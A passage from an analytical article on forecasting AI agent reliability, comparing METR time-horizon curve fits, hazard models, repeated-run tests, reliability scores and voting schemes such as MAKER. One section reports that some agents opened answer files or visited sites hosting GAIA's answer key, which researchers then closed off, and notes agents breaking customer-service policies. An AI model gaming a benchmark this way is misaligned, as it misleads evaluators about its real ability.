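The constant-hazard column is wrong even at 80%, where it is more than three times METR's figure. The other two columns match both measurements and differ by less than a factor of three at 99%. Neither is credible as a literal estimate for the agent, though, because 2.5 seconds is barely long enough to count as a task. The Weibull curve is even less plausible for people. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a *κ* of 0.37, their 99% horizon would be 0.06 seconds, which is too short even to read the instructions. The far end of these curves can't accurately describe how often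 people or agents fail at easy tasks.

The choice of curve also affects forecast dates. If horizons at every success rate double every seven months, Ord's constant-hazard assumption implies that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With the ratios in the table, the delay would be 6.6 years on the log-logistic curve and 7.5 years on the Weibull.

These conversions also magnify errors in the measurements. The log-logistic calculation reduces to

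99% horizon = 50% horizon × (80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon)^3.31

and in the Weibull version the exponent is 3.74. If the true 80% horizon were 54 minutes instead of 27, the log-logistic 99% horizon would be ten times as long, at 67 seconds. An error of a factor of two at 80% success is quite possible, because that is about the usual width of METR's error bars.

### Why the data cannot choose

Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves on 14 language models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. A joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. The two curves give almost the same horizons between 20% and 80% success, where METR has plenty of both successes and failures, but at 99.9% their horizons differ by up to a factor of 100.

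Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic's, a much larger gap than in the table above. Hamilton fitted each curve to the results on all tasks, so the two didn't have to agree at 80% as they do in the worked example, which is also why Hamilton's *κ* for the best models is higher than 0.48. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a *κ* of 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of 15 seconds and a *κ* of 0.9 gives 2.6 minutes.

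Only a very large test on easy tasks could show which curve fits better. In the worked example, the agent fails 3.5% of one-minute tasks on the log-logistic curve and 4.5% on the Weibull. A tester would need nearly 3,000 independent one-minute tasks to have a good chance of telling these rates apart, and METR has about 230 tasks of all lengths. Hamilton estimates that testing for failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

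Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, while Hamilton is agnostic. Ord also expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human *κ*, because its 50% horizon was so long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. Hamilton's fit gave it a *κ* like those of the other models, which Ord says puzzles him. The most likely explanation, which Ord himself suggests, is that the data for any single model are noisy.

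### What METR found when it changed the model

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested how much such choices matter in METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. A few such failures count heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve is flatter. This shortens the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, lengthens the 50% horizon.

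Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. That can only raise the model's success rate, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

He then tried 11 other ways of fitting the curve, including the Weibull and several that assume no formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To see which fits predicted best, he left out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, but the Weibull and most of the other logistic versions did about equally well, so this test can't distinguish between them either.

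One of Barry's alternatives, which is especially important at high thresholds, multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that the agent has at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task, however short. He took the idea from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, though he says he didn't consider the exact value of 0.995 carefully. With this ceiling a 99.9% horizon doesn't exist, because the agent's success rate is always below 99.9%. If the true ceiling were 98%, the 99% horizon wouldn't exist either.

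Errors in the human times also distort the high-reliability end of the curve. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. If METR lists a task at ten minutes when it really takes people an hour, an agent that fails it will seem to have failed an easy task. He guesses that correcting for this would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but he can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

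After that correction, the methods agreed better. For Opus 4.6, the shared-slope curve gave horizons of 7 hours 51 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 30 minutes at 80%, and the Weibull gave 6 hours 49 minutes and 1 hour 14 minutes. But the formulas above convert the first pair to a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes and the second to about 40 seconds, so two methods that differ by 15% at 50% success still differ by nearly a factor of three at 99%.

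### A typical task and the average over tasks

Moss, who fitted four growth curves in a re-analysis of METR's data, also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. Moss argued that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so "80% success on half-hour tasks" can mean either 80% on a half-hour task of average difficulty or 80% over all half-hour tasks. Moss calls the first the typical horizon and the second the marginal horizon.

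The invented agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks of average difficulty. Suppose that, at every length, a third of tasks are as hard for it as average tasks eight times longer, and another third are as easy as average tasks eight times shorter. Among half-hour tasks, it then succeeds on 33% of the hard ones, 80% of the average ones and 97% of the easy ones, or 70% overall. Its success rate is 47 points lower on hard tasks than on average ones, but only 17 points higher on easy tasks, because it can't exceed 100%. Its 80% horizon over all tasks is therefore about 14 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for average tasks. At two hours, the differences cancel, so the 50% horizon is the same for all tasks as for average ones.

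To predict how an agent will do on whatever tasks it receives, a forecaster needs the horizon over all tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss puts that horizon at 0.8 minutes and the typical one at 21 minutes. METR's published figure is 15 minutes.

Kwa and Barry disputed this in the comments. METR fits its curve to the results on all the tasks, easy and hard, so the spread in difficulty has already flattened the curve and shortened its 80% horizon. METR's method can't calculate a typical horizon. Moss conceded that METR's figure isn't the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one either.

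Barry agreed with Moss about which definition is right and had built a similar model. His 80% horizons for the best recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He thinks Moss's are shorter mainly because they include tasks whose human times METR only estimated. A bad estimate makes a task look unusually hard or easy, which exaggerates the spread in difficulty. Moss replied that there is too little relevant public data to answer this question well. The two statisticians used the same definition and much the same data, but Moss found METR's 80% horizons ten times too long and Barry found them too short by a factor of two. Neither disagreement can be smaller at 99%, where hard tasks make up an even larger share of the failures.

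### Whether the hazard really falls during a task

Mixing easy and hard tasks could also produce a *κ* below 1, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote. Hamilton and Ord later interpreted it to mean that an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the rest. If that were true, a supervisor could check the first hour carefully and the rest less closely.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours.

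| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Average if all tasks had one constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 8% |

The average success rate falls much more slowly than it would under a constant hazard, so a Weibull fit would find a *κ* below 1, even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works. At longer lengths, it fails nearly all the hard tasks, so its remaining successes are almost all on easy ones.

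Ruiqi Zhao (not the Zhao who studied Waymo's disengagements) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that this problem is general. Any log-logistic curve with a *β* of 1 or less, or Weibull curve with a *κ* of 1 or less, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even from tasks whose hazard rises. So METR's success curves can't show that the hazard falls within a task, however precisely METR measures them.

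Repeated runs of the same task can show whether tasks differ in difficulty. In the example, if the agent attempts every two-hour task twice, it succeeds both times on 36% of them. If all the tasks were equally hard, the figure would be the single-attempt success rate squared, 45% × 45%, or 20%. The agent's success rate for a single attempt at four-hour tasks is also 36%, because two runs of a two-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a four-hour task when the hazard is constant.

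Zhao turns this into a test. The tester finds how often two runs at a given task length both succeed, then finds the longer task length at which a single run is equally likely to succeed. If that length is exactly double the first, the hazard is constant within tasks. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the later minutes add less risk, so the length has to be more than double. If the hazard rises, it is less than double.

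METR runs each task several times, so Zhao could apply the test to its data. Zhao tried 626 combinations of AI model and analysis method, many of them overlapping. No combination gave a 95% interval that lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence that hazards don't fall.

There was some evidence of a rising hazard. In METR's original data, the intervals for all five of the strongest models lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard. For GPT-5, succeeding twice on a task was as likely as succeeding once on a task only about 1.2 times as long. These estimates compare runs from different batches, because runs that METR launched together might share a technical fault, which would make the hazard seem to rise. In the newer data, the same comparison was possible for only five strong models, and three of them gave the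 same result. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten strong models gave that result, though that analysis compared all runs, including those from the same batch.

The test depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't check:

- Once the difficulty of a task is fixed, its runs succeed or fail independently, at least when they come from different batches.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
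- METR's choice of which runs to repeat or leave out has nothing to do with how they turned out.
- The success curve over all tasks is log-logistic.
- A task that takes a person one hour carries the same risk as the first hour of a longer task.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because a one-hour bug fix isn't the first hour of a week-long project. If it fails, a "rising hazard" may only mean that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time they take people, as Zhao acknowledges. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports using AI assistants for much of the mathematics, code and text, then checking the results personally. The argument that mixing can imitate a falling hazard rests on older results in survival statistics and is much better supported than the finding about GPT-5 and its peers.

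In this example, the agent's 99% horizon is about 49 seconds across all tasks, but 7 minutes on the easy half and 26 seconds on the hard half. A user who can tell easy tasks from hard ones in advance can therefore delegate easy tasks more than eight times as long as a user who can't, with the same 99% reliability.

### Four successes in a row

In *The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint that Zhao summarises, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría used METR's repeated runs to calculate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four out of four attempts. On average over the models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's original data and 2.39 times shorter in the newer data.

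That reduction is fairly small. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, an agent would need an 84% chance of success on each attempt to have a 50% chance of succeeding on all four. On a log-logistic curve with a *β* of 1, that would make the horizon 5.3 times shorter. The actual reduction is smaller because runs of the same task mostly end the same way. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's calculation that all of a model's runs agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

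If the average ratio held for Opus 4.5, its four-in-a-row horizon would be about two hours. This horizon still refers to an even chance, so it doesn't bring the forecaster much closer to 99%, but it comes directly from attempts that METR ran.

### Experiments that lengthen the task

METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so researchers have also built tasks that they can lengthen one step at a time. Zhao names studies of this type by Sinha and colleagues, Hou and colleagues, and Serval, which either score errors step by step or vary the length of one task. Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task in 10,664 runs.

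In three of the tasks, the model follows a stream of instructions, such as updating account balances or editing a short string. In the fourth, it has to follow a hidden chain, where it can see each link only after looking up the previous one. The table shows how often four of the models reached the end of the chain.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
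| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

No model scored above 33% at 16 steps, but Qwen2.5 would have scored 100% on a test that stopped at four steps. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per cell. Even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

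Mittal concludes that the success rate falls geometrically with the number of steps, which is Ord's constant hazard with steps in place of minutes. A geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it clearly fails for Qwen2.5 on the hidden chain. Qwen2.5's success rate was 87% at 8 steps, so a constant hazard would give 75% at 16, whereas Mittal measured 13%.

In the longer runs, the share of steps that the models got right fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal interprets this as a hazard that rises during the run. But the hazard counts only runs that are still on track, and models rarely recovered after a first mistake, so the decline is weaker evidence than it seems because the later steps include those of runs that had already gone wrong. Shortening the model's record of earlier steps made performance worse, so long inputs probably weren't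 the main cause of the decline.

The models were mostly small or old, so their results are weak evidence about current agents. Mittal's projections to other tests deserve no weight. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

For a larger study, *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Khanal, Tao and Zhou wrote 396 separate tasks in four length groups, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours, and ran ten open models on each task three times. The average success rate was 76% on the shortest tasks, then 60%, 51% and 52% on the longer groups. The longest tasks are at least 24 times as long as the shortest, so a constant hazard per minute of human time would have left almost no successes on them.

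Khanal and colleagues nevertheless say that reliability falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. They assume that the third group has about four times as many steps as the first. Under that assumption, some models do worse than predicted, such as Qwen3 30B, which succeeded 22% of the time against a predicted 33%. The hazard in these data appears to rise or fall depending on whether one counts steps or human minutes.

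The kind of task mattered more than its length. With partial credit for unfinished work, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. An agent may need only 4 to 8 actions for a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes, while it needs 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

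Two models with similar scores on short tasks also had different scores on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 95% of the shortest tasks and 67% of the longest, while MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 94% and 83%, so no single conversion factor can be right for both.

### What to report at high thresholds

A forecaster should report the measured horizons with their intervals, and should list any 99% figure separately, label it as an extrapolation, and name the curve behind it. The 99% figure should be a range from at least two curves that fit the data. For Opus 4.5, the range is 2.5 seconds (Weibull) to 7 seconds (log-logistic). The constant-hazard curve gives 4 minutes, which should be included only with a warning that this curve misses the measured 80% horizon.

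Even that range is too narrow, because the inputs are also uncertain. Zhao's fit to METR's newer data gives the same model a 50% horizon of 294 minutes, almost unchanged, but a steeper curve. The log-logistic 99% horizon then becomes 57 seconds, more than eight times the earlier figure.

The success rate at a fixed task length is much more stable than the task length at a fixed success rate, because the curves are so flat near the top that a small change in success rate moves the horizon a long way. On ten-minute tasks, the three curves in the worked example give Opus 4.5 success rates of 98%, 88% and 87%. A tester could also check these rates by running a hundred ten-minute tasks, which would produce about 2 failures if the first curve is right and 12 or 13 if either of the others is.

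A forecast for such tasks might then read: "In November 2025, Opus 4.5 probably succeeded on 87% or 88% of ten-minute software tasks. If horizons at every success rate double every six months, the best agents will reach 99% on these tasks about 39 months later on the log-logistic curve and 48 months later on the Weibull." The constant-hazard curve would give 8 months. Someone who plans to rely on the agent in 2027 can see that the date depends on a curve nobody has tested at 99%.

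The report should also say which tasks the figure covers. An average over mixed tasks will be too pessimistic for a user who gives the agent only easy tasks and too optimistic for one who gives it only hard ones. Repeat success on each kind of task helps to distinguish the easy kinds from the hard ones, and METR already has the runs to calculate it. Checking failures by hand matters most for very short tasks, because a few failures there can determine the slope of the curve. If those failures are real mistakes, the agent's success rate may have a ceiling below 99%, and the forecast should say that longer horizons alone won't remove it.

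## Checking whether reliability improves as fast as capability

The forecast for ten-minute tasks assumed that horizons at every success rate double equally fast, and METR's measurements mostly support this for 50% and 80% success. On METR's curves, however, the failure rate on a given task usually does not fall as fast as horizons grow. People often assume it does, but that does not follow from equal doubling rates.

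### How fast failures fall when horizons double

The odds of failure are the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding. On METR's log-logistic curve, for a task of length *t*,

odds of failure = (t ÷ h)^β

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. If *h* doubles every *D* months, then after *m* months

odds of failure later = odds now × 2^(−m × β ÷ D)

The odds of failure therefore halve every D ÷ β months. The length of the task drops out, so the rule is the same for a five-minute task and a five-hour one. When failures are rare, the odds are almost equal to the failure rate, which then halves at the same pace. (The Weibull curve gives nearly the same rule for rare failures, with *κ* in place of *β*.)

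If *β* is 1, the odds of failure halve each time the horizon doubles. The worked example for Claude Opus 4.5 gave a *β* of about 0.6. With that value and a horizon that doubles every 4 months, the odds halve every 6.7 months. They fall tenfold in 22 months, while the horizon grows tenfold in 13.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours today and keeps that *β* and that doubling time:

| Months from now | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Failures on half-hour tasks |
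|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 12 minutes | 30% |
| 12 | 16 hours | 1.6 hours | 11% |
| 24 | 128 hours | 13 hours | 3.5% |
| 36 | 1,024 hours | 102 hours | 1% |

After three years both horizons are 512 times as long, but the agent's failure rate on half-hour tasks has fallen only about 30-fold. Reliability on a fixed task can improve much more slowly than the horizon grows, even if the horizon trend never slows and the ratio between the two horizons stays constant.

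The two horizons grow at the same rate only while *β* stays constant. If the success curve gets flatter from one model to the next, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, and failures on short tasks fall even more slowly than the rule predicts. The 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon if the curve gets steeper.

### METR's evidence on the 80% horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days since 2019 and the 50% horizon every 207 days, a difference well within the margin of error. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between 0.8 and 1. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so their similar doubling times mean that the curve's steepness showed no clear trend over those six years. By the D ÷ β rule, failures on a fixed task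 halved every seven to nine months, and each additional nine of reliability took 23 to 29 months.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That is reasonable as long as the success curve keeps its shape. But if agents fail even trivial tasks at some fixed rate, as one of Barry's alternative fits assumes, the trend at 99% could stall while the other two continue.

Later models fit the 2025 pattern less well:

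| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 11 |

Between the first two models, the 50% horizon doubled 2.3 times and the 80% horizon only 0.8 times. A forecaster in November 2025 could have concluded that reliability had almost stalled. Ten weeks later, Opus 4.6 more than doubled the 80% horizon. Over the whole year, the 50% horizon doubled about 3.6 times and the 80% horizon a little over twice. Each measurement could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and METR enlarged its task set before testing Opus 4.6. The gap of 1.5 doublings therefore suggests that the 80% horizon may be lagging, but doesn't prove it.

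The fitted curves also show how much the flattening raises the failure rate at a fixed task length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 20% of 15-minute tasks. Opus 4.5's curve gives 15%, but a curve with the same horizon and Sonnet's steepness would give about 5%. Some of the flattening may come from METR's method, since Barry showed that a few failures on very short tasks flatten the curve for the strongest models. When he gave every model the same slope, Opus 4.6's ratio fell to about 5, within the old range. But a shared slope forces the two trends to be identical, so this method can't show whether they differ.

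Published figures for the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview range from 3 hours 6 minutes to about 4 hours. Either would be roughly three to four times Opus 4.6's, so the 80% trend seems to have continued into 2026. We can't tell whether the 80% trend kept up with the 50% trend, because METR warned when it added the model to its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

Part of the growth in the 50% horizon is an improvement in reliability. METR's staff read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI model from a year later. GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets aren't directly comparable, since o1 solved more of the tasks and its failures came from harder ones.

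### Twelve measures of how an agent behaves

The most thorough test of whether reliability keeps up with capability uses twelve scores instead of time horizons. Rabanser and colleagues based the scores on four properties that engineers look for in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Score | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
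| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs of the same task |
| | Action mix | The kinds of action in each run |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | The cost and time of each run |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with and without technical errors |
| | Environment | Success with original and reformatted data and tools |
| | Prompt | Success with original and reworded instructions |
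| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence and outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule |
| | Harm | How severe the broken rules were |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the agent has to change bookings or issue refunds while following company policy. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

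Each agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. In some further runs, the researchers made 20% of the agent's calls to other software hit a fault, such as a timeout. In others, they renamed data fields and changed date formats, or reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules and rated the severity of each violation.

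The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, where the Brier score is the measure of predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare but severe harm.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while the overall reliability score rose slowly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The individual scores moved very differently:

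- Agents often succeeded on a task in one run and failed it in another. They chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- Most models coped well with faults and reformatted data, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, especially on GAIA.
- Newer models' confidence was closer to their average success rate. They became better at telling which tasks they would fail on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse.
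- The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

The exceptions to the slow progress, listed in an appendix, are predictability and safety on τ-bench and robustness on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that progress is easier on τ-bench than on GAIA because τ-bench is a closed simulation with a fixed set of actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start a completely different search. They didn't test this explanation separately from other differences between the benchmarks, such as task difficulty.

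### The corrected score and the repaired test

The first version of the study covered 14 models. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability didn't rise nearly as fast. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

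The researchers also corrected the outcome consistency score, after four readers pointed out a mistake. The new formula for each task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs, or five failures, give 1. Four out of five gives 0.36, and three out of five gives 0.04. The old formula overestimated the variation between runs and gave 0 to every task on which the runs were not unanimous. An agent that went from three successes in five to four would have shown no progress at all, so the old score was a poor way to measure a gradual trend.

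They also closed three routes to GAIA's answers. Agents could open a file containing the answers, folder names revealed which benchmark they were taking, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answer key. An agent that finds the key succeeds every time, which makes it look more accurate and more consistent than it is. Other faults made agents look less accurate than they are. For example, a missing component made every task with a spreadsheet fail, and because those tasks failed in every run, the agent also scored as perfectly consistent on them.

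### Should the scores rise with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues designed the scores to be independent of accuracy, so one could object that they shouldn't be expected to rise as models improve. Suppose one agent succeeds on 50% of tasks and another on 80%, and each loses a tenth of its successes when a user rewords the instructions. Both get a prompt robustness score of 0.9. But after rewording, the first agent fails on 55% of tasks and the second on 28%, so the second agent's failure rate, which matters most to someone deciding whether to stop supervising, is about half the first's.

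They respond to a related objection, that capable enough models will be reliable anyway, by saying that this holds only near 100% accuracy. Below that, equally accurate agents can behave very differently, and the tracker's leaderboard supports this. Two agents with accuracy of about 50% have outcome consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67. By the formula above, two attempts at the same task end differently 28% of the time for the first agent and 21% for the second.

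The scores still depend partly on accuracy. An agent that always states its average success rate *a* as its confidence gets a Brier score of 1 − a(1 − a). That is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, although its stated confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, but it can be high at either extreme, because an agent that almost always fails is very consistent. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeds on 17% of tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that succeeds on 79% scores 0.81.

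Across the 15 agents, accuracy and the overall reliability score have a correlation of about 0.9. Reliability rises with accuracy, but over a much narrower range:

| Measure | Lowest of the 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |

Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and is already close to its maximum, so the overall score couldn't have risen as steeply as accuracy even if agents had improved a lot. An agent also gets lower action scores for consistency when it succeeds by different routes, though many users won't mind the variation. The two slopes therefore can't show that reliability is improving a given number of times more slowly than capability. A forecaster also can't put the reliability score into the formula for nines,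 because a score of 0.87 isn't a success rate.

The individual scores are more useful. The three most accurate agents, at 79% to 80%, have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81. They would have scored higher, about 0.83 or 0.84, by giving their average success rate as their confidence on every task. The most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so its confidence gives users almost no warning of which fifth of the tasks it will fail.

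### Whether two benchmarks are enough

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover only a small part of what agents do, and that a different scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools) could change the results. Pan and colleagues add that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. Scores can also vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.5 has a consistency score of 0.61 on one of Rabanser and colleagues' benchmarks and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

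The τ-bench sample also has only 26 tasks, so each one counts for nearly four percentage points. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about eight points, even with five runs per task, because runs of the same task mostly end the same way. With so few tasks, slow progress is hard to distinguish from none. The choice of tasks also affected some scores. Removing the 24 faulty ones improved predictability and safety for almost every agent, but not consistency or robustness.

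Neither benchmark contains the software engineering tasks that dominate METR's set. The study therefore doesn't contradict METR's 80% trend, since agents could simply be improving faster at programming than at browsing or customer service. A direct test would calculate the same scores on METR's repeated runs for every model since 2023. Until then, the study is good evidence that accuracy can rise without consistency or useful confidence, but weak evidence about how fast either one improves in general.

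### Retries and checks

Developers can make an agent more reliable without waiting for a better model by letting it try again, having something check its work, or splitting the task into smaller pieces. How much this helps depends on whether an agent that fails once is likely to fail again.

GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of METR's tasks of about two hours and always failed on another third. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the remaining third, and a perfect checker picks out any success. It would then succeed on 50% of tasks with one attempt, 58% with two and 62.5% with three. The limit is about 67% however many attempts it makes, because retries never help with the third of tasks on which it always fails. Without a checker, taking a majority vote wouldn't help even on the mixed third, because the majority would be as likely to be wrong as right.

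An imperfect checker is more realistic. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time and tries again whenever a checker rejects its work. The checker accepts all good work and catches 80% of bad work. If every attempt at every task has the same 10% chance of failure, the user receives bad work 2.2% of the time, and the agent needs about 1.09 attempts per task. But if half of the failures come from tasks on which the agent always fails, the agent will retry those tasks until the checker accepts a bad answer, and the user will receive bad work 6% of the time.

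Stopping after a few rejections and passing the task to a person would remove most of those cases, but it would require some supervision. The low discrimination scores matter because an agent's own confidence could otherwise be an easy way to check its work. At 0.54, the agent can hardly tell its good work from its bad, so it needs an outside check, such as automatic tests or a person.

### A million steps without an error

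*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is an impressive example of reliability without a better model. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. In earlier tests, leading models had to write out the whole solution, and they became unreliable beyond five or six disks (31 or 63 moves).

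Their system, MAKER, works in three ways:

1. It asks for one move per call. Each call receives the strategy, the current position and the last move, and returns the next move and the new position.
2. It takes a vote on every move. Several calls answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
3. It throws away any response that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.

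If each call is right with probability *p*, and wrong calls all give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

where *k* is the required lead. The model's error rate was around one in 1,000 calls. For the whole puzzle that gives:

| Required lead | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1,049 | practically zero |
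| 2 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

MAKER solved the puzzle without an error, but it needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. According to Meyerson and colleagues' formulas, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves, because a longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. But the cost rises steeply with the number of moves per call. With an error rate of 1% per move, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one, because two calls would almost never agree on all 1,000.

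The calculation also assumes that calls make their mistakes independently. To check this, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. But at one error in 1,000, each run had only about ten errors, so up to a quarter of them could still have been shared. Some errors were shared in the full run, where more moves had two wrong first votes than chance would explain, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding long and badly formatted responses removed some of these shared errors. Responses above about 700 tokens (pieces of words) were wrong around 10% of the time.

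Few real tasks meet the conditions that made this possible. The researchers gave the model a correct strategy, so it never had to plan. The position on the pegs contained all the information it needed for the next move, so it didn't need a record of its earlier reasoning. Every move had one right answer, so a program could count votes by exact match. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program also solves the puzzle perfectly, but say they wanted to test whether language models can carry out long processes, not to find a solution.

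METR wouldn't count most tasks that split this easily as long ones. It regards a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Voting on each step of such a task is much harder, because two good programmers may choose different next steps.

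Where the conditions hold, voting adds a nine much sooner than waiting for better models. Suppose a step fails 10% of the time and errors are independent. Requiring a lead of three votes instead of two cuts the error rate from 1.2% to 0.14%, almost a nine, for about 1.3 more calls per step. The horizon trend in the earlier example takes 22 months to produce the same improvement. If a tenth of the errors are mistakes that every call makes, however, voting can't get the error rate below 1%, and only a better model or a different kind of check can.

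### Keeping these gains out of the trend

Retries, checks and better scaffolds bring one-time gains in reliability, whereas a trend is supposed to measure the change from one model to the next. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, with a new scaffold based on Anthropic's Claude Code. Correcting some grading errors by hand raised its score further.

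A forecaster should use the same scaffold, number of attempts and checks for every model in the series, or rerun the older models with the new setup. Suppose a developer adds voting between two releases six months apart, and this cuts the failure rate tenfold. A forecaster who attributes the drop to the model will calculate that the failure rate halves every 1.8 months and predict another tenfold drop within six months. If the next release uses the same voting and the underlying failure rate halves every 6.7 months, that drop will take 22 months.

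## Carrying a benchmark projection over to real work

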